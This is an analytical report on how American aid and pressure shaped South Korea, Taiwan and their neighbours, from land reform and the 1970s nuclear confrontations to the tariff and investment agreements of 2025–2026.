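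About 900,000 refugees had fled from North to South Vietnam, and the United States paid for resettlement. It also supplied goods for sale, as it did in Taiwan. Most of Taiwan's aid goods were materials for farms and factories, but South Vietnam used much of its aid to import consumer goods, which let people in the cities live better than the country's own production allowed. Some of the larger projects were poor choices, such as rebuilding a railway that ran parallel to coastal shipping routes. As a communist-led insurgency spread, American officials moved money from imports to efforts to control the countryside. Economic policymaking collapsed after the army overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. Meanwhile, Taiwan sold South Vietnam growing amounts of cement, steel and machinery.

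Gray argues that attributing South Vietnam's failure to the war leaves the war itself unexplained. South Korea and Taiwan also had rebellions in the late 1940s and an enemy that claimed their territory, but their governments survived. He traces the difference to the administrations that the colonial powers left behind and to land reform.

### Japanese and French administration

Japan governed Korea more closely than France governed Vietnam, a colony of similar size. The Japanese administration in Korea grew from about 10,000 officials in 1910 to 87,552 in 1937, around half of them Japanese. France ran Vietnam with some 3,000 French officials, a figure that excludes Vietnamese staff. Korea therefore had about fifteen Japanese officials for every French official in Vietnam.

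Japanese officials in Korea and Taiwan surveyed farmland, recorded who owned it and taxed owners on what the land could produce. They also spread better seeds and fertiliser and extended irrigation. The French mainly wanted Vietnam's crops and minerals, so they built railways and canals to the ports but largely left the villages alone. They gave local allies large grants of land in return for their support. Their schools served a small elite.

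Much of the Japanese system survived the end of Japanese rule. Nearly 40,000 Koreans had worked as officials just before the Second World War, and Taiwan had 46,944 Taiwanese civil servants in 1945, mostly in junior posts. In South Korea, American forces revived the colonial bureaucracy and police and suppressed the local bodies that Koreans had set up after Japan's surrender. In Taiwan, some Japanese officials stayed into 1946 to train their replacements. Both governments therefore had people who knew how to collect taxes and put down opposition.

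North Vietnam counts against this argument, because it inherited the same French administration as the South, yet its rulers built a state strong enough to win the war. Japan's legacy did not ensure good government either, since Rhee used his bureaucracy to reward supporters. In *The Role of Foreign Aid in Development*, a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, Labs (1997) adds that Japan had shut Koreans out of politics, which contributed to the instability of the 1940s and 1950s. The colonial inheritance does more to explain how South Korea and Taiwan kept order than why they later grew so fast.

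### Three land reforms

In the early 1960s only 23% of farming families in government-held parts of the Mekong Delta, South Vietnam's main rice region, owned all the land they worked. The communists had cut rents and given land to poor peasants in the areas they controlled. South Korea and Taiwan had faced a similar threat, but their governments had reduced communism's appeal by giving land to tenants.

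Taiwan's reform began in 1949 by capping rents at 37.5% of the yearly crop. Rents had averaged 56.8% in a survey the year before. A tenant who harvested 1,000 kilograms of rice would have kept 432 at that average rent and at least 625 under the cap. Leases also had to be written and last at least six years.

In 1951 Taiwan's government began selling public land, most of which it had confiscated from the Japanese, especially their sugar companies. Buyers paid two and a half times the land's yearly yield, in twenty half-yearly instalments. The "land to the tiller" law of 1953 then broke up private estates. A landlord could keep about three hectares of average rice land, and the government bought the rest and sold it to the tenants. It paid landlords in bonds and in shares of state companies, both worth less than their official value. The two rounds of sales transferred 24% of the island's farmland,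 according to *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024).

In South Korea, the American military government sold formerly Japanese land, about 14% of all farmland, to the tenants who worked it. Landlords then used their influence in Rhee's government to delay further reform. Gray argues that Rhee gave way partly because of American pressure and partly because of the Korean War, which weakened the landlords and showed how popular the North's land reform was. Under the Land Reform Act of 1950, the government bought all land that owners did not farm themselves and anything above three hectares. It paid one and a half times the land's yearly crop, spread over five years, which one study cited by Labs described as expropriation.

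Diem's reform of 1956 let South Vietnamese landlords keep more than 100 hectares. It also restored landlords' claims over hundreds of thousands of families in areas that the communists had held, so many peasants were worse off. The table compares the three main laws.

| Country | Year of main law | Land a landlord could keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1953 | About 3 hectares | Tenant households fell from 36% of the total in 1950 to 22% in 1961 |
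| South Korea | 1950 | 3 hectares, if the owner farmed it | Families owning land rose from 48% in 1945 to over 90% |
| South Vietnam | 1956 | Over 100 hectares | About one farming family in ten had benefited by 1961 |

Wolf Ladejinsky, an American economist who had helped design Japan's land reform, urged Chiang Kai-shek to sell the sugar company's land in Taiwan and later advised Diem. American advice therefore does not explain why Diem did so much less. The Nationalists were newcomers who owned little land in Taiwan, so reform took almost nothing from their own supporters. Diem depended on officials from landowning families, who would have had to carry out the reform against their own interests. Gray also thinks American aid officials had become less interested in redistribution by the mid-1950s. South Vietnam passed a generous law in 1970, too late to affect the war.

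Even in Taiwan, it is unclear how much of the land reform was due to America. American aid paid for a large part of it, and a joint American and Chinese commission supervised it. But Huang (2015), in *Taiwan's Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle*, attributes the reform mainly to Chen Cheng, who had long wanted land reform and came to power in Taiwan for unrelated reasons as the mainland fell.

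### What land reform did for farming

Rice yields in Taiwan rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961. Kim and Wang find that the sales of public land explain at most a sixth of that rise and that the land-to-the-tiller law had no measurable effect. Economists had long believed that land reform caused much of Taiwan's agricultural growth.

Kim and Wang compared about 250 townships. Places with more reform also differed from those with less in other ways, such as access to roads and factories, so a direct comparison would be misleading. For the public land, they instead used how much land Japanese owners had held in 1941, which largely determined how much was later available to sell. For the 1953 law, they compared townships with many estates just above the three-hectare limit to those with many just below it.

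The sales of public land seem to have worked by letting farmers choose their crops. Tenants of the sugar company had been required to grow cane, and many switched to a second crop of rice once they owned the land. Tenants of private landlords had not faced this restriction.

The law of 1953 also made farms smaller. Kim and Wang estimate that it cut the median farm in the average township by 0.3 hectares, from about half a hectare. They calculate that such a small farm could not feed one adult, but they appear to underestimate its output because they apply the calorie content of cooked rice to harvests measured dry. Dry rice has almost three times as many calories per kilogram, so the farm could probably have fed about two adults, though not a whole family. Women in these townships moved into factory work, especially textiles, but too few did so to explain Taiwan's industrialisation.

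Fertiliser and better seeds probably did more for rice yields than land reform did. Fertiliser use per hectare nearly doubled between 1950 and 1961, and about $188 million of American aid went towards buying it. A rice variety introduced in 1956 produced 10–20% more in field trials. If Kim and Wang are right, land reform deserves less of the credit, but American aid still deserves a good deal of it.

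South Korea's land reform seems to have raised yields more. *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025) compares 125 counties before and after the reform. Where the share of land farmed by tenants had been 10 percentage points higher, rice yields grew by about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960. Secondary school enrolment in 1955 was also about one percentage point higher, while the effect on primary schooling was less certain. However, the Korean War also took place during this period, and counties with more tenant farming may have recovered from it better for reasons unrelated to the reform.

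The two countries may have differed because their tenants paid different kinds of rent. Korean tenants usually gave their landlord half the crop. Suppose extra weeding would produce another 100 kilograms of rice, and a farmer would do the work only if he kept at least 60. He would do it if he owned the land, but not as a tenant who kept 50. Taiwanese tenants generally owed a fixed amount and already kept any extra rice, so owning the land gave them less additional reason to work harder. In Kim and Lee's model, the Korean reform raises farm productivity by 9%, but a similar reform lowers it if tenants already keep 80% of the crop, because the loss from limiting farm size then outweighs the gain from ownership.

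None of these comparisons measures the political effects of land reform. If the reform kept the Nationalists in power, every township benefited, and comparing townships would not reveal that benefit. Some evidence comes from Japan, where American occupation authorities had pushed through a similar reform. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, find that the Japanese reform increased support for conservative parties and reduced support for socialists and communists, and that the effect persisted into later generations. South Vietnam's experience also suggests that political stability was the larger benefit, though its government had many other weaknesses.

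### The Philippines

The Philippines was an American colony until 1946 and had many of the same advantages as South Korea. In 1970 more than 80% of adults in both countries could read. The United States signed a defence treaty with the Philippines in 1951 and kept large naval and air bases there. American savings financed most of the country's net investment in the 1950s, and American aid continued for decades. In 1960 the Philippines was still slightly richer than South Korea.

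Its exporters also had better terms in the American market. Philippine goods entered the United States duty-free until the mid-1950s and paid reduced duties until 1974, and American quotas let Philippine sugar sell above the world price. This is strong evidence that market access alone did not produce industrial growth. Easy sugar sales may even have held the country back by enriching the landowners who dominated its congress. In 1952 an American aid official, Robert Hardie, recommended a thorough land reform. Philippine politicians rejected it, and Washington did not insist.

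American patronage also had drawbacks. In return for access to its market, the United States required the Philippines to keep the peso at two to the dollar unless the American president agreed to a change. That condition lapsed in 1955, but the peso stayed overvalued until the early 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan also overvalued their currencies in the 1950s, though by their own choice.

Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines from 1966 to 1986, borrowed heavily to pay for public investment. By 1979 total investment had reached 31% of output, about the same as in South Korea, and manufactured exports were growing. But output per head fell by 3.3% a year between 1980 and 1986, and foreign debt rose to 93% of output. If investment alone had produced South Korea's growth, the Philippines should have done nearly as well. Over Marcos's whole presidency, income per head grew by only 0.8%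 a year, despite about $33 billion (in 1997 dollars) in foreign aid and loans.

Labs attributes much of the difference to corruption and its effect on investment. Under Park, South Korean officials took payoffs from businesses, but projects usually had to pass feasibility studies and fit the national plan. Marcos gave his friends monopolies and contracts, and many projects were set up to provide money to steal. The Philippines also relied more on protected home industries, so fewer firms had to satisfy foreign buyers.

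Labs concludes that foreign aid may have hurt the Philippines by keeping Marcos in power. Washington supported him, as it had Rhee, partly because it feared a communist takeover. Even under his bad government, aid helped build roads and schools, and infant mortality fell.

James Lee's *US grand strategy and the origins of the developmental state* (2020) gives Washington more responsibility for the difference. Lee argues that Washington tried hardest to speed up growth in the allies most threatened by Communist China and North Korea, so American aid agencies helped build states and supported economic planning in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He mainly compares Taiwan with the Philippines, where the communist threat was weaker. The Philippines faced communist rebels at home but had no communist state across a land border or narrow strait.

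In a 2017 talk, *U.S.-China Rivalry and the Origins of Taiwan's Developmental State*, Lee presented this as an alternative to explanations based on colonial rule or domestic politics. If Lee is right, the Philippines received a different kind of American patronage than Taiwan did, not merely less of it. South Korea's export drive offers some support for this view. Labs cites a study in which the American aid agency reported that by 1964 its staff were working inside South Korean export agencies, finding foreign buyers and advising firms on their products. But the aid agency was judging its own work, and the export boom had begun three years earlier.

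South Vietnam is harder to fit into Lee's argument. It faced a communist state across its border and received enormous American aid, but it never became a developmental state. Planning agencies were not enough either. In the Philippines, Marcos founded a national planning authority in 1972 and filled the bureaucracy with trained economists and engineers, but they could not stop him from directing money to his friends. American help with planning probably helped only where rulers wanted the plans to work.

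### Hong Kong's growth without American aid

Hong Kong's income per head grew by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1990, nearly as fast as in South Korea and Taiwan. The United States gave it some help for refugees but far less aid than it gave its client states. American policy had damaged Hong Kong's economy in the early 1950s, when an embargo on communist China during the Korean War cut off much of the trade that passed through its port.

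Hong Kong turned to manufacturing. Cotton mill owners from Shanghai had moved there as the Communists advanced, bringing money, managers and sometimes machines they had ordered for their mainland factories. Refugees supplied cheap labour. The colony's factories made cloth and clothing, then plastic goods, toys and electronics. The government charged almost no tariffs and did not direct loans to chosen industries.

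Hong Kong therefore shows that an East Asian economy could grow rapidly without large American aid or a developmental state. But it was a trading city with a fine harbour, and it was already richer than South Korea or Taiwan in 1950. It had little farmland to reform and could import its food, much of it from China. South Korea had to raise the incomes of millions of farmers and build railways and power stations across a country damaged by war, so aid would have been much harder to replace there.

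The colony also had a patron in Britain, which kept a garrison there and supplied its courts and senior officials. Hong Kong's cotton goods entered Britain duty-free, although in 1959 the colony's exporters agreed to limit their shipments. Beijing could have taken the colony by force but found it more useful as a place to earn foreign currency. Unlike Taiwan, Hong Kong did not have to support a large army.

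Hong Kong, like South Korea and Taiwan, had access to the American market. By 1970 the United States bought about two-fifths of Hong Kong's exports of locally made goods, more than any other country. Hong Kong's exporters paid ordinary American tariffs and faced many of the same textile limits as their South Korean and Taiwanese competitors. Hong Kong's experience suggests that an open American market mattered more to the region's growth than American aid did, though that market did little for the Philippines, whose firms and government made poor use of it.

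### Whether strategic aid usually raises growth

A few chosen countries cannot show how strategic aid usually works, so economists and political scientists have compared many recipients at once. Countries in trouble often receive more aid, which can make it look as if the aid caused their slow growth. To address this problem, researchers have looked for changes in donors' motives that have little to do with the recipients' economies.

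David Bearce and Daniel Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, compared the effects of Western aid before and after the end of the Cold War. They expected aid to work better after 1990, when fewer recipients had the kind of leverage over donors that Rhee had enjoyed. They found that Western aid was associated with faster growth and more economic reform after 1990 but not before. Much else changed around that time, including the spread of freer trade, so the end of Cold War rivalry may not be the only reason.

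*Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, by Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring (2018), found that aid promised to a country while it held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council did less for growth than aid promised at other times. Ten countries hold these seats for two years at a time, and donors often give them more aid while they can vote. The result also held for Africa alone, where countries take turns under fairly strict rules, so a seat is less likely to reflect how well the economy is doing.

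Both studies suggest that strategic aid usually does less for growth, which fits Rhee's South Korea and Marcos's Philippines, but they do not show that it failed in South Korea or Taiwan. Suppose 50 countries receive strategic aid, and it adds three percentage points to yearly growth in two of them and nothing in the other 48. The average gain is 0.12 points, too small for most studies to detect, even though two countries gained a great deal. Picking those two afterwards and treating them as typical would be just as misleading as looking only at the average.

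A Security Council vote also matters much less to a donor than the survival of a frontline state. A donor that wants a vote only has to please a government for two years and has little reason to care whether its economy grows. The United States expected to defend South Korea and Taiwan for decades, so American officials had a reason to want power stations and exports as well as loyalty, because stronger economies would eventually let both pay for more of their own defence.

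## What dependence cost, from the nuclear programmes of the 1970s to the tariff deals of 2025–2026

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for so much, from weapons to nuclear reactors, that Washington could stop their rulers from doing things they badly wanted to do. In the 1970s it made both governments give up work towards nuclear weapons. It was slower to object when those governments jailed and killed their own citizens. In 2025, when both countries were rich, President Trump used access to the American market to obtain pledges of investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

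### The reprocessing plant South Korea gave up

A nuclear power station turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Because plutonium can also fuel reactors, a government can order such a plant without admitting that it wants a weapon.

Rhee had funded nuclear research in the 1950s partly with a bomb in mind, but President Park went much further. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, traces Park's decision to seek a bomb largely to Washington's announcement in 1970 that it would withdraw a division of American troops. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, use a 1978 CIA study to describe the secret programme that followed, Project 890. Park approved work on a nuclear warhead in December 1974. About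 fifty people worked on the warhead, and by mid-1976 more than 250 were working on missiles. The CIA thought the warhead team was quarrelsome and technically weak.

South Korea could not buy a reprocessing plant without foreigners noticing. In November 1974 officials warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that it was negotiating for one in France, and that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. A year later the Korean ambassador argued that the French plant was too small to matter. When Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, the ambassador called the point "devastating".

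Washington's most useful leverage over South Korea was a pending loan for a reactor called Kori-2. The lender was the Export-Import Bank, an American agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a 1975 memorandum from Lodal and Elliott to Kissinger, reported that officials had agreed to tell the Koreans they could lose this loan if they went ahead with the French reprocessing plant. The officials feared that North Korea would ask its allies for a similar plant and that China and the Soviet Union would feel threatened.

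South Korea refused twice, in September and October 1975. Its acting foreign minister asked why the United States let Japan reprocess fuel but suspected South Korea's motives. He had a reasonable legal case, since South Korea had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that April. It had done so largely because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. One State Department bureau also questioned how far Washington could legitimately press a treaty member to give up a small plant with plausible peaceful uses.

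Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, nevertheless urged Kissinger to keep pressing the Koreans. They thought the Koreans were partly bluffing and that Seoul expected the Americans to back down. They proposed warning Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits. Without adjusting for inflation, that was about as much as all the aid South Korea had received in 1960.

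The sources differ on whether American officials also threatened the alliance. Habib and Lord ruled out threats to the security relationship, while Hayes and Moon write that Washington threatened to break it. The pressure probably grew. In a December 1975 cable, Kissinger had his ambassador ask whether South Korea would put at risk both American nuclear help and "mutuality of interest", according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). The United States had some 40,000 soldiers in South Korea, so that phrase could have implied a threat to the alliance. The same cable offered help with making reactor fuel if South Korea cancelled the plant.

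On 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister told the American ambassador that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its decision on nuclear reprocessing, according to the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). South Korea ended its negotiations with France that month. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that Korean files released in 2008 also date the decision to end the talks to early 1976 and attribute it to American opposition. Canada and France had cooperated with the United States, so South Korea could not simply buy elsewhere. Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports.

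Park did not suspend Project 890 itself until December 1976. By then, reassurance may have mattered as much as threats. After North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border that August, the United States sent warships and flew practice bombing runs, a stronger response than Park had expected. The CIA also cited his scientists' poor performance and the lack of an immediate need for a bomb. He resumed the missile work in September 1977, but American officials had already made him accept a 180-kilometre range limit.

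### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor that could make enough plutonium for two bombs a year. In 1972 American intelligence concluded that Taiwan's government wanted to be able to build and test a bomb, but would hesitate to do so because a test might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington. The table lists the main confrontations documented in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified cables.

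| Date | What American officials found or suspected | What Taiwan gave up |
|---|---|---|
| September 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | All activities related to reprocessing |
| March–April 1977 | Research better suited to bombs than to power stations | The laboratory that could extract plutonium; the reactor, until it met American conditions |
| July–September 1978 | Work on enriching uranium with lasers | All research on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water |
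| 1988 | A new facility for extracting plutonium | The facility, and the research reactor for good |

In 1977 Washington demanded far more of Taiwan than it asked of South Korea. It told Taiwan to send its plutonium to the United States and avoid any activity that American officials decided could help make a bomb. Teams of American experts inspected Taiwan's laboratories. In 1978 the State Department told Chiang Ching-kuo, now president, that Taiwan's laser work had put export licences for new reactors in doubt, and that the consequences of another case "would be drastic". Chiang complained that the Americans were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he gave them the assurance they wanted.

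Fear of abandonment made Taiwan comply but also gave it a reason to cheat. In January 1979, just after the United States recognised Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

The Americans discovered the last breach through a spy, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute. He disappeared with his family in January 1988, and the National Security Archive says the CIA had taken him out of the country. By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) argues that the controls that came out of these confrontations still mattered a decade later.

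It is doubtful whether the two countries were worse off without the bomb. They lost a possible safeguard against American withdrawal, but they kept American protection and gained large civilian nuclear industries. A bomb might also have provoked the attack it was meant to prevent. They more certainly lost the freedom to decide whether to build one. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* quotes Park as saying in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop nuclear arms if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. American officials would not let him prepare for that loss, but they also would not promise to keep the umbrella in place permanently.

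### Martial law and the control of labour

American officials never supervised Taiwan's military courts as closely as its nuclear laboratories. Nationalist troops had killed many thousands of Taiwanese after the revolt of 1947. In May 1949 the government declared martial law, which lasted 38 years. It banned new political parties and tried civilians in military courts, which jailed tens of thousands of people and had several thousand shot. Jacoby, who evaluated the aid programme for Washington, thought it succeeded partly because Washington chose not to press for political reform.

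That judgement assumes that a less repressive government would have managed the economy worse. The Nationalists did face Communist agents in the early 1950s. But in 1960 they jailed Lei Chen, the publisher of a liberal magazine, for ten years when he tried to organise an opposition party. Jailing him had little to do with defending the island, and American aid continued.

South Korea's government heavily repressed the workers who made the exports. A law of December 1971 let it restrict collective bargaining and strikes. Intelligence agents watched unions, and police broke up protests. In November 1970 Jeon Tae-il, a young garment worker in Seoul, had burned himself to death to demand that employers obey the existing labour law.

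A dispute in the wig industry helped to bring Park down. In August 1979 nearly 200 women from the YH Trading Company, which was closing, occupied the headquarters of the main opposition party. Police stormed the building, and one worker, Kim Kyung-sook, died. When the opposition leader, Kim Young-sam, asked Washington to stop supporting Park, the ruling party expelled him from the National Assembly, and the United States recalled its ambassador in protest. Demonstrations spread through Busan and Masan. On 26 October Park's intelligence chief shot him during an argument over how to handle the protests.

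### What American officials knew about Gwangju

General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army on 12 December 1979 and extended martial law nationwide on 17 May 1980. The next day, students protested in the southwestern city of Gwangju, and paratroopers beat and stabbed them and bystanders. After soldiers fired on a crowd on 21 May, residents took up arms and the troops withdrew. The army retook the city on 27 May. South Korean governments have confirmed about 200 deaths, but many families believe the true number is higher.

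Many Koreans held the United States responsible because an American general, John Wickham, had operational control of much of the South Korean army. The American government said in its official 1989 account that the paratroopers were outside his command and that it had no advance knowledge of their move to Gwangju. But the army's 20th Division, which retook the city, had been under Wickham's control until Korean commanders withdrew it. American officials accepted its use because they thought it would behave better than the paratroopers.

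Declassified cables that the journalist Tim Shorrock published in 1996 are further evidence of American responsibility. About ten days before the killings, American officials knew that Chun's government was planning to use troops against student protests. The ambassador, William Gleysteen, urged restraint but had approval to say that the United States did not oppose using the army to back up the police if necessary. On 22 May, when the US government already knew that soldiers had killed civilians, senior officials at the White House decided to put restoring order first and leave pressing for political change until later.

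These records do not show that Americans ordered or wanted a massacre. The Americans had reason to fear that North Korea would exploit the turmoil, and objecting might not have stopped Chun. But they never made a serious threat to see whether he would yield, even though pressure over a reactor loan had helped sway Park four years earlier.

On 5 June 1980, about a week after the army retook Gwangju, President Carter sent the head of the Export-Import Bank to Seoul. A commercial official at the American embassy later said the trip had assured the South Korean government "that support would continue", according to Multinational Monitor (1982), a magazine critical of large companies. The official added that the embassy had lobbied for American firms to supply two more reactors. By the magazine's count, the bank had lent $3.6 billion for projects in South Korea, including $2.5 billion for reactors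 built by the American company Westinghouse. American companies would have lost sales if Washington had withheld such loans to punish Chun.

### American pressure and the opening of 1987

American officials did sometimes save lives. When South Korean agents kidnapped the opposition politician Kim Dae-jung in Tokyo in 1973, the Americans intervened quickly, and he survived. In 1980 a military court sentenced him to death on a charge of instigating the Gwangju uprising. Aides to the incoming president, Ronald Reagan, let Chun know that he could visit the White House if he spared Kim. Chun commuted the sentence in January 1981 and arrived in Washington days later. Kim lived to become president in 1998, but the visit also gave Chun the public recognition he wanted.

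Washington pressed harder in June 1987, when huge crowds demanded direct presidential elections. Chun prepared to send in the army. On 19 June the American ambassador, James Lilley, gave him a letter from Reagan urging restraint and warned him against martial law. Chun called off the deployment that day, and on 29 June his chosen successor accepted direct elections.

The timing suggests that the warning mattered, but Chun had other reasons to hold back. Office workers had joined the students in protest, some officers did not want another Gwangju, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the following year. American pressure helped most when Koreans had already made repression risky for the government.

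Congress put more pressure on Taiwan than the White House did. In 1984 gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a journalist and American citizen, at his home in California. Members of Congress held hearings and threatened arms sales. When opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986, Chiang Ching-kuo did not arrest them. The next month he told the publisher of the Washington Post that he would end martial law, and he did in July 1987. His choice of listener suggests he cared about American opinion, which mattered more once Taiwan had lost its defence treaty. But the opposition had been organising for years at great personal risk.

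### Who gained and who paid

Many of the people who suffered under authoritarian rule also gained from growth. Factory workers in both countries earned far more in 1987 than their parents had. But South Koreans in manufacturing still worked more than 50 hours a week, and when the government eased repression that summer, they staged over 3,000 strikes and won large pay rises. Their employers could evidently have paid them more before then. It is harder to say whether earlier rises would have slowed investment, since the chaebol put much of their profit into new factories.

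Owners of favoured companies gained most, because they received cheap credit as well as cheap labour. Officials and officers gained power, and in Taiwan families from the mainland held most senior posts for decades. Park had concentrated heavy industry in the southeast, and the region around Gwangju received little of it. Higher national income did not compensate political prisoners or the families of the dead, and neither the United States nor their own government asked them to agree to the exchange.

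American patronage made some of this repression easier by supplying weapons, paying part of the governments' bills and protecting rulers who had little support at home. But North Korea, which had no American help, was a harsher dictatorship, so the alternative to a client dictatorship was not necessarily a democracy.

### The tariff agreements

Trump announced tariffs of 25% on South Korea and 32% on Taiwan in April 2025. South Korea had expected better, because a trade agreement in force since 2012 let most of its goods into the United States duty-free. Both countries negotiated lower rates in return for investment. The main documents in South Korea's deal, a joint fact sheet and a memorandum on investment, date from 14 November 2025. Taiwan agreed on terms on 15 January 2026 and signed a fuller trade agreement on 12 February.

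The table compares the terms, using output of about $1.87 trillion and foreign currency reserves of about $430 billion for South Korea, and output of about $900 billion and reserves of about $600 billion for Taiwan.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| General tariff agreed | 15% | 15% |
| Investment pledged | $350 billion | $250 billion by companies |
| Further support | – | $250 billion in government credit guarantees |
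| Pledged investment as share of yearly output | 19% | 28% |
| Pledged investment as share of reserves | 81% | 42% |
| Yearly limit | $20 billion, on $200 billion of the total | None fixed |

Taiwan's sum looks heavier, but private firms will choose and own most of the projects. They had already planned some of the spending, since the chipmaker TSMC had announced $165 billion of investment in Arizona by March 2025. Taiwan's government pays on the credit guarantees only if borrowers default.

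South Korea's pledge gives Washington more control. Of the $350 billion, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and can include loans, guarantees and companies' own investment. The other $200 billion is cash. The American president chooses the projects on the advice of a committee led by his commerce secretary, after consulting the Koreans. If South Korea declines to pay for one, he may raise tariffs again. The two countries split a project's income equally until South Korea has recovered its money with interest, and then the United States takes 90%.

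Suppose South Korea puts $10 billion into a plant that earns $1 billion a year, and receives half the earnings, or $500 million. At 4%, interest would take $400 million of that in the first year, leaving only $100 million to repay the principal. South Korea would need about 41 years to recover its money with interest. The memorandum lets the two sides reconsider the split if repayment looks likely to take more than 20 years. It also says projects should be commercially reasonable, so South Korea's return depends heavily on how Washington chooses them.

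The yearly limit was South Korea's main success in the negotiations. President Lee Jae-myung warned in September 2025 that paying $350 billion in cash without American help to protect the won could cause a crisis like that of 1997, when the country nearly ran out of foreign currency. The limit is $20 billion, about 1% of South Korea's annual output and 5% of its reserves. South Korea may also ask to delay payments that threaten to destabilise the won. Lee helped his country keep dollars by pointing to its weakness, as Rhee had done to obtain them.

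The American economist Dean Baker argued that South Korea should have refused the deal. He estimated that a tariff of 25% instead of 15% would reduce its exports by about $12.5 billion a year, so its government could compensate exporters for much less than it had promised to invest. But the pledge is an investment rather than a gift, however poor the terms, and South Korea was also bargaining over its defence. The November fact sheet includes an American commitment to defend the country, a Korean plan to raise military spending to 3.5% of output, and Korean purchases of $25 billion of American arms by 2030.

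### Terms on chips and the courts

Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips in August 2025, but the tariff he imposed in January 2026 covered only a narrow group of them. Taiwan's agreement would protect its firms from a broader tariff if they build in the United States. A company may import chips equal to 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity tariff-free while building it, and 1.5 times its capacity once it is finished.

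For example, a company building a plant designed to make 10,000 wafers a month, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, could import 25,000 a month duty-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards. Once the plant was running at full capacity, the company could supply the American market with 25,000 tariff-free wafers a month, including 10,000, or 40%, made in America. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

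The United States promised South Korea terms on chips no worse than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade as South Korea's, which in practice meant Taiwan's. South Korean negotiators therefore did not have to guess what Taiwan would get.

On 20 February 2026 the American Supreme Court ruled by six to three that the emergency powers law Trump had used to impose the general tariffs did not authorise tariffs. He replaced them with a 10% tariff under another law, which allows such a tariff for only 150 days unless Congress extends it. In March his trade officials opened investigations that could justify longer-lasting tariffs on more than a dozen economies, including South Korea and Taiwan.

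South Korea might have used the ruling to reopen its agreement, but the court did not touch the national security law behind the car tariff. In January Trump had threatened to raise the tariff on South Korean cars from 15% back to 25%, which would add $3,000 to the duty on a $30,000 car, because the National Assembly had not yet passed a law to carry out the investments. The assembly passed the law in March, after the ruling. Taiwan's agreement needed approval from a legislature that the opposition controlled.

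### Chips, ships and memory

Both countries now make things that the United States cannot easily replace. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs for AI. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips. South Korea is also the world's second-largest shipbuilder, after China, while the United States builds well under 1% of the world's merchant ships. Since 2024 Korean yards have been overhauling American naval supply ships, partly because American yards have such long backlogs.

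These strengths are hard to use as threats. If Taiwan stopped selling chips to the United States, American technology companies would suffer badly, but so would Taiwan, which has no other protector and no other market as willing to pay. Cooperating slowly or setting conditions is more credible. Taiwan requires TSMC to introduce its newest production methods at home before using them abroad, and South Korea offered help with shipbuilding in return for lower tariffs. After American immigration agents detained 317 South Koreans at a Hyundai and LG battery plant in Georgia in September 2025, Seoul pressed for easier visas, and Washington had to consider how the plant would open without Korean technicians.

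The agreements may also use up the leverage that helped the two countries negotiate them. Each chip plant in Arizona makes American buyers less dependent on Taiwan, and each Korean investment in an American shipyard transfers some expertise. This shift will take years, because a plant also needs suppliers and experienced engineers. Some Taiwanese worry that the United States will then have less reason to defend the island. It is uncertain how much Taiwan's protection depends on chips, since American presidents protected the island when its main exports were sugar and rice.

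Helping the patron can also bring punishment from the patron's rival. In October 2025 China banned its companies from dealing with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder that had invested in a yard in Philadelphia. China suspended the ban a month later during a truce with Washington.

### How dependence changed

Dependence in this report means what a client would lose after adjusting to the patron's withdrawal. By that measure, South Korea depends much less on the American economy than it did under Rhee. American aid paid for 87% of its imports in 1957. In 2025 the United States bought about a sixth of its exports, worth 6–7% of its output, and South Korea could have sold many of those goods elsewhere at a lower price.

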